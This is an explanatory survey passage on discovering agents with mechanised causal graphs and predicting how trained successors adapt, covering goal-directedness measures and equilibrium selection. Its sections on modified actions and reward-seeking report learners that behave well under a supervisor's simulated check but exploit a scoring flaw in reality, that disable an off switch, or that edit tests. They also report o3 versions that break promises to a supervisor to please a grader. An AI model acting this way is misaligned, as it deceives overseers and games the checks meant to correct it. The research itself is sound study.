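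An experiment in the proof would reveal each decision. Suppose a path leads from a decision D to U, one of the same agent's utilities. The experimenter makes every variable along the path copy the one before it, so that the agent gets 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0. The agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last function on the path, so that the agent gets 1 for choosing 0. The agent changes its rule in response, even if the experimenter has cut off U's children.

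If the experimenter instead cuts off everything that D affects, all decision rules become equally good. The agent then picks the first one in its fixed order, so it doesn't respond to changes in U's mechanism. The edge Ũ → D̃ therefore meets both conditions for a terminal edge, and Algorithm 2 labels D and U correctly.

We still have to show that there are no false labels. Suppose W is not a utility. With W's children cut off and all other mechanisms fixed, changing W̃ can't affect any agent's expected utility. No agent then has a reason to change its rule, so no terminal edge leaves W̃. The fourth assumption rules out terminal edges into the mechanism of a variable that isn't a decision. The terminal edges therefore run only from utilities to the decisions that affect them, and by the first assumption the groups they form are the agents.

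### Which assumptions a real successor breaks

Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about separate groups the most restrictive and the others more benign. For a trained successor, the assumption of perfect optimisation seems at least as doubtful. The successor would have to optimise perfectly under every intervention and in every situation, including ones it has never encountered. If the robot needs 700 trials to learn a new rule and the experimenter stops after 500, the experiment will show no response. A frozen policy also won't respond unless the experiment includes retraining.

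Fortunately, detecting a decision takes much less than the full theorem. Kenton and colleagues list four conditions for it:

- The model includes a utility of the agent, or a variable on the way to one.
- That variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour.
- The experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy.
- The agent is able to respond to those changes.

An experimenter who meets only these conditions will find the decision, but may also label as decisions some variables that aren't.

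Experimenters also can't count on a trained system to follow a fixed order among equally good rules. When p = 0.5, neither direction is better, and the rule a robot learns may depend on the random numbers used in training. Suppose it happens to learn "right" in the run with q = 0.9 and "left" in the run with q = 0.1. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the robot still responds to the parcel when steering has no effect. The edge Ũ → D̃ would lose its terminal label, and Algorithm 2 would find no agent in the corridor. Repeating each run many times and comparing how often the robot learns each rule should prevent this mistake.

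Complete control over the mechanisms is realistic in a simulator, where, as Kenton and colleagues note, experiments take few resources. It is usually impossible elsewhere. A designer can move parcels and repair wheels, but a company can't make its customers respond to an automated sales agent in whatever way would best reveal the agent's goals.

The assumption that terminal edges enter only the mechanisms of decisions is closer to a definition, because a terminal edge is meant to mark something that responds for the sake of its effects. The disputes here are about what else the model should include.

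The assumption about separate groups fails when an agent can reach its own utility only through its decision rule. It also fails when two agents share a utility, as a predecessor and its successor often do.

### A predecessor and successor with the same goal

Kenton and colleagues illustrate a shared utility with an *assistance game*, in which a human knows what they want and a robot has to infer it from what the human does. The human and the robot each make two decisions, and they share a single utility node. Algorithm 1 produces what Kenton and colleagues believe is the correct mechanised graph. But terminal edges connect the shared utility to all four decision rules, so Algorithm 2 assigns all four decisions to one agent.

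The mistake can matter to a predecessor. Suppose the designer chooses where to put the parcel, the robot steers without seeing it, and each gains 1 if the robot fetches it. The robot succeeds 75% of the time if they choose the same side and 25% if they choose opposite sides. A single agent would pick both rules together so that they match. A separate designer and robot could each count on a different side and end up with an expected gain of 0.25, even though they want the same thing. A designer who relied on the labels would miss this risk.

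Kenton and colleagues suggest that such agents might be separated using a condition called *sufficient recall*, which requires that no single agent's decision rules form a loop. Here the designer's rule and the robot's depend on each other, so they can't both belong to one agent with sufficient recall. But if the robot can see the parcel, the loop disappears and Algorithm 2's merged agent passes the check. That does no harm in this example, because a robot that steers towards a visible parcel succeeds 75% of the time wherever the designer puts it. The condition could also wrongly split one agent in two, since an agent that can't remember its own earlier choice may have rules that form a loop.

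### Labels that depend on the choice of variables

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. For the thermometer example, Algorithm 2 gives these:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

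Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable. A designer chooses a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wants that thermometer in order to get correct readings. In general, if the modeller leaves out a utility, its parents get labelled as utilities, and if the modeller leaves out a decision, its children get labelled as decisions.

For a predecessor, though, the wrong selection can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the designer's model of the corridor includes only D and X, and the parcel stays mostly on the right throughout the experiments. The robot changes its steering when p changes, and X has no children in this model, so the edge X̃ → D̃ is terminal and Algorithm 2 labels X a utility. The robot appears to be aiming for the right-hand square. A designer who believed this would expect it to keep going there after the parcel moved.

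In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame. The frame includes the boundary between the system and its surroundings, the choice of causal variables, and the standards for having a goal and for adapting. They use *Discovering Agents* as evidence that the choice of variables can determine whether a model contains an agent at all.

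Abel and colleagues argue that whether something adapts depends on the frame, and they regard the choice of frame as arbitrary. A frozen robot that turns left when a sign points left is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule linking signs to actions counts. A predecessor has less freedom to choose, because its model has to contain the particular change it has in mind and the particular results it cares about. Once the model contains both, whether the successor's rule responds to that change is a question of fact, even if the word "agent" remains open to dispute.

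### Responses that a direct test misses

Leave-one-out discovery finds only direct responses. In an actor-critic system, it finds no arrow from the environment to the actor's rule, because the actor responds to the environment only through the critic.

Suppose a robot of this kind has learned to fetch parcels in the corridor, and its critic rates "right" at 0.7 and "left" at 0.3. Leave-one-out discovery holds the critic's rule fixed while testing whether the actor responds to where the parcel is placed. The experimenter moves the parcel, the ratings stay the same, and the actor keeps steering right. If the critic can relearn, it will rate "right" at 0.3 and "left" at 0.7, and the actor will turn left.

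To predict what the successor will do after a change, a predecessor should therefore let all the other mechanisms respond as they would in practice. Holding them fixed instead helps to find the route the response takes.

Algorithm 2 finds two agents in this system, an actor and a critic. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's rating of the actor's action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the real reward. Neither agent has the reward as its utility, yet the system as a whole behaves as if it were pursuing the reward. Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser diagram, with only the action, the state and the reward, in which a single agent pursues the reward. They consider this diagram equally accurate.

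*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* points out that they gave no argument for using the coarser diagram, and supplies an argument. It treats the two diagrams as descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail. The coarser diagram is legitimate if it is a valid *causal abstraction* of the detailed one, meaning that the causal relationships still hold after variables are merged. A predecessor that cares only about where the robot goes can use the coarser diagram, but a predecessor that plans to change or freeze the critic needs the detailed one.

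### Criticisms of the method

The most basic objection is that the results depend on a distinction between ordinary variables and mechanisms that the method doesn't define. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on *Discovering Agents*, make this criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and usually goes towards it. The algorithms find no agent if the modeller draws the cheese's position and the mouse's movement as ordinary variables, but they find one if the modeller redraws these as mechanisms, although the causal structure is the same.

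Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, raised a similar problem in the comments on the post by Kenton and colleagues. To apply the definition to a physical system, a modeller has to know what counts as a policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is one, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. In his reading, the paper shows how hard it is to identify agents but doesn't give a full procedure for doing so.

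Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on dividing up the variables, but said that repeated trials provide a natural way to do so, as when the bandit's mechanised graph is derived from two rounds of play. He argued that evolution in other surroundings would have given people another reflex, which makes the reflex a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat embodies the decisions of its designers. He was also interested in "proper agents", which can adapt without going through evolution, design or training again. He thought that humans would qualify and that ants probably wouldn't.

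Everitt's answer works well for a successor that learns over many similar trials. If the cheese changes sides from trial to trial and the mouse sees it each time, the cheese's position is an object-level variable. If the cheese stays on one side for a long series and the mouse learns where it is, the cheese's usual position belongs to a mechanism. A predecessor that knows when its successor learns can make this distinction fairly easily. The objection is stronger for a successor that faces a situation only once, or that can revise its whole policy after a single event, because there is no series of trials from which to derive the distinction.

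MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithms give only a yes-or-no answer. They propose measuring how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, on a scale from 0 for random movement to 0.69 for always going towards it. The measure needs no mechanism variables, and an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly can still score above 0.

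MacDermott and colleagues' method evaluates behaviour only under observed conditions. They acknowledge this as its main drawback, and suggest that interventions of the kind used in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour in one setting. The drawback is serious for a predecessor, which is usually asking about new conditions.

It is unclear whether anyone could run the experiments. MacDermott and colleagues describe the discovery algorithm as theoretical and not usable in practice. When a commenter on the post by Kenton and colleagues asked how much computation the algorithm would need, Everitt replied that the work's main value was conceptual clarification, and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". The paper had put more weight on experiments, though it also proposed using them as thought experiments.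 *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the journal version's abstract, is more careful than the original and offers an algorithm for discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

The thought experiments have already proved useful. Asking what would happen to the click predictor if people reacted differently cast doubt on a design that had looked safe, without anyone having to build a recommender.

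Real experiments are also more practical for a predecessor than the count of 480 makes them seem. Most of those comparisons serve to reconstruct the whole graph, including facts a designer already knows, such as that steering doesn't move the parcel. A designer considering one change can train some robots with the parcel mostly on the right and others with it mostly on the left, leave everything else as it will be in use, and compare the rules they learn. The designer doesn't have to decide which variables are mechanisms or whether the robot is an agent.

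## Measuring adaptation in trained systems

Two robots with the same goal and the same experience may respond differently to a change because their training algorithms use that experience differently. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows this for reinforcement learning when something alters the learner's action before it takes effect, such as a supervisor overriding a dangerous move or a damaged motor making the wrong one.

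### Learners whose actions something alters

Langlois and Everitt add one function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual model of reinforcement learning. It gives the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this probability equals π(a | s). Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks what the learner would do in other states before letting it act.

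Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows from action a in state s. After each step they adjust the entry for the action the system carried out, moving it towards

R + γ Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. The algorithms differ in which next action a′ they use. Sarsa has two versions here, since the action its policy picks may not be the one that happens. Evolution strategies have no such table, and simply search for policies that earn more in total.

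| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Response to altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest value | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | one drawn from the learner's own policy | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one the system carries out | allows for later alterations, but not for one to the current action |
| Evolution strategies | none | allows for all of them |

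P_A doesn't appear in Q-learning's update. If a supervisor turns "exploit" into "abort", Q-learning lowers the value of "abort" and leaves the value of "exploit" unchanged. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world without the supervisor, as long as every action still happens often enough in every state.

The algorithms were tested in a small environment where the learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the learner enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a penalty of 3. One time in ten, the learner goes to the opposite place from the one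 it chose.

All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same policies. The average rewards below follow from the rules, without discounting:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

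In Q-learning's table, its choice has a value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but the choice actually earns −2.6. Always completing the task honestly would have earned 1.8. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in simulation, which lets it exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning may be the best of these algorithms for a developer, because its failure makes the faulty scoring obvious.

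Q-learning and virtual Sarsa showed the same insensitivity in two other environments. It was good in one, where they didn't disable an off switch that could interrupt them, and bad in the other, where they drank whisky that made their later moves erratic. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

A designer can change the response by changing what the learner records. Suppose the corridor robot has crossed wires (p = 0.25). If Q-learning credits each score to the direction the robot steered, it learns to steer left, which succeeds 70% of the time. If it credits the score to the direction the robot actually went, it learns that going right succeeds 90% of the time, so the robot keeps steering right and succeeds only 30% of the time.

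So a learner can adapt to one mechanism and not to another. The second robot would still follow the parcel if it moved, but would never learn to compensate for the crossed wires. These results describe simple learners after very long training, which have no beliefs about a supervisor. Their responses show only whether the update reflects the effects of the alteration.

### What an adaptive agent must have learned

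A more capable successor might adapt as soon as it hears about a change, without any new training. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what such an agent would have to know. Write σ for a change to the environment, π_σ for the agent's policy after the change and π*_σ for the best policy after it. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. Their theorem applies to an agent whose regret is at most δ after every change in a large set Σ:

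E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ for every σ in Σ

The set includes every *local intervention*, which changes a variable's value without reference to the other variables. For example, a local intervention could fix the parcel on the left or swap left with right. The set also includes every lottery over such changes, and changes that hide some of the agent's observations.

The conclusion is that someone who knew the agent's utility function, and its policy after each change, could work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss some weak causal links. The proof relies on several assumptions:

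- The agent's action affects its utility directly, and doesn't affect any other variable that influences the utility.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The model includes all common causes of its variables, though the agent needn't observe them.
- The probabilities and payoffs aren't so finely balanced that a real influence has no effect on expected utility.

The first assumption excludes the icy corridor, because steering affects the robot's position, which affects the score. Richens and Everitt expect that a longer proof could drop this assumption. For now, we can remove the ice, so that the robot always ends up where it steers.

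The proof uses the point where the agent becomes indifferent between two actions. Suppose we don't know q, the chance that the parcel is on the right. We tell the robot that the parcel will be placed as usual with probability m and will otherwise be on the left. The chance that the parcel is on the right is then mq, so the robot should switch from left to right when mq passes one half. If it switches at m = 0.556, we can infer from its choices alone that q is 0.5 / 0.556 ≈ 0.9.

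The same method can find causes further back. Suppose the day shift puts the parcel on the right 90% of the time and the night shift 60%. If we fix the shift and repeat the procedure, the robot switches at 0.556 for the day shift and 0.833 for the night shift. The difference shows that the shift affects the parcel's position. Repeating this for each variable in turn recovers the whole model.

Regret makes the exact switching point uncertain. With δ = 0.05, the robot may choose either direction when m is between 0.528 and 0.583, so we know only that q is between about 0.86 and 0.95. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments to see how regret affects the accuracy of the recovered models.

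The paper also proves a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy after any of these changes. But the main theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model when it chooses. A lookup table with the right action for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem, because anyone could reconstruct the model from the table.

The theorem is most useful to a predecessor in its contrapositive form. If a successor's training data can't reveal how two relevant variables affect each other, the successor can't reliably adapt well to every change in them without learning more. The theorem doesn't imply that a successor that performs well in training will adapt to changes.

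### Adapting to new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue many different goals in an environment that doesn't change. Here the agent's actions can affect the state of the world, as they do on the ice. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has to achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

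√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P, the chance that the robot goes where it steers, is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.09 with goals of up to 51 steps and at most 0.03 with goals of up to 501 steps.

In the proof, we give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. For example, we could ask the robot on the ice to steer right 50 times and let it choose whether to aim for ending up on the right more than k times or at most k times. A good robot pursues the likelier goal, so its choice should switch when k is about three-quarters of 50.

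Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needn't have learned any of these probabilities if it is good only at goals it can reach with its next action.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the goals got longer, at the rate the theorem predicts. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of the state.

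Adapting to new goals takes less knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. Suppose one variable affects another at the same moment. An agent that knows how the pair changes over time can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which variable causes the other. But it needs to know this to adapt when someone intervenes on one of them. So even if a successor follows a wide range of instructions, its predecessor can't assume it will also adapt when a mechanism changes.

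### The mechanism and the belief about it

Both theorems leave out the possibility that an agent is wrong about what has changed. Richens and Everitt's agent receives a correct description of each change. In the icy corridor, these are the robot's choices and success rates when its belief may be wrong:

| | Robot believes the parcel is mostly on the right | Robot believes the parcel is mostly on the left |
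|---|---|---|
| Parcel really is mostly on the right | steers right, 70% | steers left, 30% |
| Parcel really is mostly on the left | steers right, 30% | steers left, 70% |

The robot's choice depends only on what it believes. If an experimenter always moves the parcel and tells the robot at the same time, the experiment compares only the top left and bottom right cells, and the experimenter can't tell whether the robot is responding to the move or to the announcement. To find out, the experimenter has to change one without the other.

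*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether language models learn to please their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs in training, instead of doing what users or developers want. The two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want. The researchers therefore changed only the models' beliefs, giving them false ones in which the grader rewarded something different from what people wanted.

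To teach each model what the grader and another authority preferred, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because capable models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

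An early version of the method changed the belief about one authority at a time, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for instance, read that EU law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. The final method therefore trains two copies of a model on opposite claims. In one copy the grader prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks, and the other authority prefers the alternative. In the other copy the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use f:

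R(grader wants f, other doesn't) − R(other wants f, grader doesn't)

A positive difference means that the model acts in line with the grader. The researchers usually convert the two rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that rates near 0% or 100% remain comparable with the rest.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, each to please a known authority. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did so and the extra training was too weak to change that.

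### Results across training stages

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each version to cover three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew over that run. Differences between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less.

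They tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often an early and a late version broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Approximate difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
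| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In both columns the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The late version usually broke its promise even before the extra training, and believing that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed that. Its behaviour changed mainly when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

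Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points on one coding style. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

In a mechanised graph, the grader's scoring rule can affect the model's policy in two ways. The model can form a belief about the rule and act on it, or training can reinforce whatever the rule rewards even if the model has no such belief. The experiment sets the belief directly, so it measures only how the model acts on it. The late version's behaviour does depend on what it believes about the grader. But the experiment didn't change the real scoring rule, so it doesn't show how quickly the model would detect such a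 change, or how further training under the new rule would affect the model.

The measure is also relative, because each pair of copies swaps the beliefs about both authorities. A model would score zero if it gave equal weight to the grader and its developers, or if it ignored both. A score of zero might also mean that the model didn't recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some environments. The researchers found that neither better absorption of the documents by later versions nor several other explanations could account for the trend. However, the trend comes from a single training run, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

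### Comparing behaviour with the best possible

Other researchers measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, which is easy to confuse with how well it adapts. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on how well a goal predicts behaviour. A corridor robot whose steering has jammed to the right gets the top score of 0.69, because going right happens to be the best policy. If the parcel moves to the left, the robot still gets 0.69, because the measure counts doing as badly as possible as equally strong evidence of a connection with the goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative sign to policies that do worse than chance, which would at least distinguish the two cases.

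They tested the measure on a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still acted optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take ability into account. They define goal-directedness as

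(actual score − score from random actions) / (best score the system's abilities allow − score from random actions)

so that 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities and 0 means it does no better than chance. In the corridor, random steering succeeds 50% of the time and the best policy 70%. The jammed robot therefore scores 1 while the parcel is mostly on the right and −1 when it is mostly on the left. A robot that adapts scores 1 both times. A single measurement can't tell the two robots apart, but measuring before and after the change can.

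Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in spring 2025 on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, with an error of about 10%. The researchers estimated each model's ability from separate subtasks, such as judging the height of one block, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it used that ability fully. Most models did worse than their simulated results, and they often took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but all eight models are well behind current ones.

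Correcting for ability matters when a successor fails to respond to a change, because it may not be pursuing the goal or it may be unable to work out what the change requires. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests an agent's abilities before altering its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it.

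### Language models and changed payoffs

The most direct tests change the consequences of a language model's actions and measure whether it acts differently. Huynh, Nguyen-Lam and Han (2026) did this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with five commercial models, using a game where players contribute to a shared fund and risk a loss if the group contributes too little. Several models identified which action had the higher expected payoff at each level of risk, but their contributions changed little as the risk changed. When playing with partners whose strategies were fixed, none of the models consistently chose the best response.

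A fixed-policy model would have predicted those contributions fairly well. But the experiment can't show why the models responded so weakly, since their choices may have depended on something other than the payoff, such as fairness. It also doesn't test how the models would behave after training on the new payoffs.

When a model does choose the profitable action, it may be repeating what it has read about a well-known game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) changes the payoffs of classic games so that the familiar human behaviour is no longer the most profitable choice, which can show whether a model is responding to the payoffs or repeating what it has read. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to divide some points, and the other normally gets nothing by rejecting the offer. In the altered version,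 rejecting it earns 40 points, so a model that still accepts 30 is repeating the familiar behaviour.

Some changes in behaviour are unrelated to payoffs. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reversed the order of the options in a card game and changed nothing else. This changed 21% of decisions by a Qwen model, 27% by an OLMo model and 19% by a Mistral model. An experimenter who alters the payoffs and sees a fifth of a model's decisions change therefore needs to compare that result with the effect of a change that leaves the payoffs alone before concluding that the model has adapted.

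All of these game experiments give the model a description of the payoffs. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) instead changes how a video game works and lets systems discover the change by playing. It compares their scores after further learning with those in the original game. This tests how systems respond to the mechanism itself, but a policy can change without affecting the score, as it would for the corridor robot when q passes 0.5.

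A model may have the right information and still not act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents moving around a grid and found that the model often contained task-relevant information when it acted badly. Only a small fraction of the changes in its chosen action came from corrections to its explicit beliefs. Editing the model's written reasoning strongly redirected its preferences, while editing an internal signal that predicted its decisiveness had much less effect. So if a successor behaves the same way after a change, a predecessor can't conclude that the successor hasn't noticed the change.

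## Predicting the decision rule the successor will adopt

If the robot in the corridor learns that the parcel is now usually on the left, it has only one good rule to switch to, and its designer can find that rule with simple arithmetic. Other successors are harder to predict. Several rules may be equally good, or the best rule may depend on another agent that is also adapting. The successor may have a false belief about the change, or it may be so capable that its predecessor can't work out its best rule.

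### Rationality relations

Let m be the values of all the mechanisms other than the successor's decision rule. The rationality relation of Hammond and colleagues gives a nonempty set r(m) of rules that the successor might adopt. If the successor plays a best response, r(m) contains every rule with the highest expected utility given m. With the corridor's starting numbers, the set contains only "steer right". If q is exactly 0.5, it contains every possible rule, including those that pick a direction at random.

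When a model has several decisions, each decision rule must be a rational response to all the others. Hammond and colleagues call such a combination of rules a *rational outcome*. If every agent has one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the equilibria of the game.

### Two successors that need to match

Suppose two successors each go left or right without seeing what the other does. Each earns 2 if both go left, 1 if both go right and 0 if they go different ways. If one goes left with probability x, the other earns 2x on average by going left and 1 − x by going right. These averages are equal when x = 1/3. The game therefore has three equilibria: both go left, both go right, or each goes left with probability 1/3.

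Now the payoff for both going left falls to 0.5. Going left earns 0.5x, which equals 1 − x when x = 2/3.

| Equilibrium | Chance that each goes left, before | After | Each earns, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both pure equilibria remain equilibria after the change. In the mixed equilibrium, the successors go left more often after left becomes less rewarding, because each successor's probabilities have to keep the other indifferent between left and right. When left is less rewarding, the chance of meeting someone there has to be higher for left to be as good as right.

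Relying on that prediction would be unwise. A successor that thinks the other is even slightly more likely than x to go left should always go left, so successors that learn from each other will tend to move away from the mixed equilibrium. The change also raises this threshold, x, from 1/3 to 2/3. If a successor's estimate of the chance that the other goes left is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that it goes left itself falls from 2/3 to 1/3, whereas the mixed equilibrium implies that it rises.

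### What holds in every equilibrium

To answer a question about a game, Hammond and colleagues give a set of values, one for each rational outcome (here, each equilibrium). In the matching game, the chance that both successors go left is 0, 1/9 or 1 before the change and 0, 4/9 or 1 after it. A modeller can ask whether something is true in every equilibrium or in at least one, or can report the highest and lowest values. For example, after the change, each successor earns at most 1 in every equilibrium. They also both go left in at least one equilibrium, but this was true before the change and does little to help predict what they will do. If the modeller has some reason to think one equilibrium likelier than another, Hammond and colleagues also allow a probability distribution over them.

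Watching the agents can shrink the set of possible equilibria. In the hiring example, the average worker gets 5 in equilibria where nobody goes to university, 4 in one where half of the hard workers go, and 3.5 in those where everyone goes. Seeing a worker at university rules out the first kind, so that worker's expected payoff is 4 or 3.5. If we learn that the workers' rule is "always go", only 3.5 is left.

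It is less clear how much an equilibrium observed before a change reveals about the one that follows it. When asking what would have happened under different circumstances, Hammond and colleagues describe two options: work out every decision rule afresh, or keep as much as possible of what was known about the old rules. They mostly use the first because it is simpler. In the matching game, that approach leaves all three equilibria open, even if the successors have gone left together a thousand times.

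### Choosing between equilibria

Game theorists have stricter definitions of equilibrium that rule out some of the less plausible ones. Hammond and colleagues illustrate two of them with a pair of warehouse robots. The first robot moves quickly, which may break things, or slowly. The second sees which it did and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages but may obstruct the first robot. Their expected payoffs, with the first robot's given first, are:

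| | Second robot patrols | Second robot doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| First robot moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First robot moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols whatever happens. But if the first robot moved slowly, the second would do better not to patrol. A *subgame perfect* equilibrium requires good choices even in situations that never arise, so the second robot must patrol only after a quick move. The first robot then gets 2 at either speed, and we still can't predict which it will choose. In a *trembling hand perfect* equilibrium, each robot's choice must also remain best when the other has a small chance of making a mistake. The first robot gains if the second mistakenly fails to patrol after a quick move and loses if it mistakenly patrols after a slow one, so the first robot should move quickly.

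These definitions suit a successor that thinks ahead about everything that could happen. They are riskier for a trained successor, which may never have practised in the situations the definitions use to rule out equilibria. In the matching game they rule out none of the three equilibria, since all three meet both definitions.

The fixed order of preference that Kenton and colleagues assume helps a little more. An order that starts with "always left" removes the mixed equilibrium, because an indifferent successor would go left. It doesn't determine whether both go left or both go right, since neither successor is indifferent in either case. Kenton and colleagues' experiments test one response at a time, so this doesn't affect them, but a predecessor needs to know what the two successors will settle on when both are free to respond.

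Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, instead model equilibrium selection explicitly. An intervention can change the selection rule, just as it can change a mechanism, a payoff or the set of players. If the rule selects the most rewarding equilibrium, the two successors switch from left to right when the payoff falls. If the rule keeps their previous choice, they stay on the left and get 0.5 each, because neither can gain by moving alone. The first rule seems more likely for successors that can talk to each other, and the second for those that continue learning from their earlier behaviour.

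A modeller who uses a selection rule must also assume that the intervention doesn't alter the rule. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) makes this an explicit condition of its model. A change that lets the two successors communicate would probably violate this condition.

### Models with no equilibrium, or one that nobody reaches

Mechanisms that form a cycle can also have no solution. Suppose two successors each choose left or right. One wants to match the other's choice, the other wants to choose differently, and neither can randomise. Each has a best response to any rule the other adopts, but no two rules are best responses to each other. If both can randomise, they are in equilibrium when each chooses left half the time. Hammond and colleagues note that an equilibrium exists if every agent has sufficient recall and can randomise separately at each decision. Without sufficient recall,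 there may be no equilibrium.

Even a unique equilibrium may be a poor prediction, because repeated responses can move away from it. Suppose one successor sets its dial to x = 6 − 2y and the other sets its dial to y = x. The only equilibrium is x = y = 2. But if x starts at 3 and they take turns responding, x goes to 0, then 6, then −6, and the swings keep doubling. Dadgostari and Nazemi give a similar example. They also prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if the responses around each loop always shrink differences by at least some fixed proportion. In that case, repeated responses lead to it.

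### Successors with mistaken beliefs

Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know the values of the game's parameters. A real successor responds to what it believes, and experience may not correct a false belief. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent that is unsure which causal model is true, acts on its beliefs and revises them in light of what it observes. They define a *steady state* as a set of beliefs and an action that meet two conditions:

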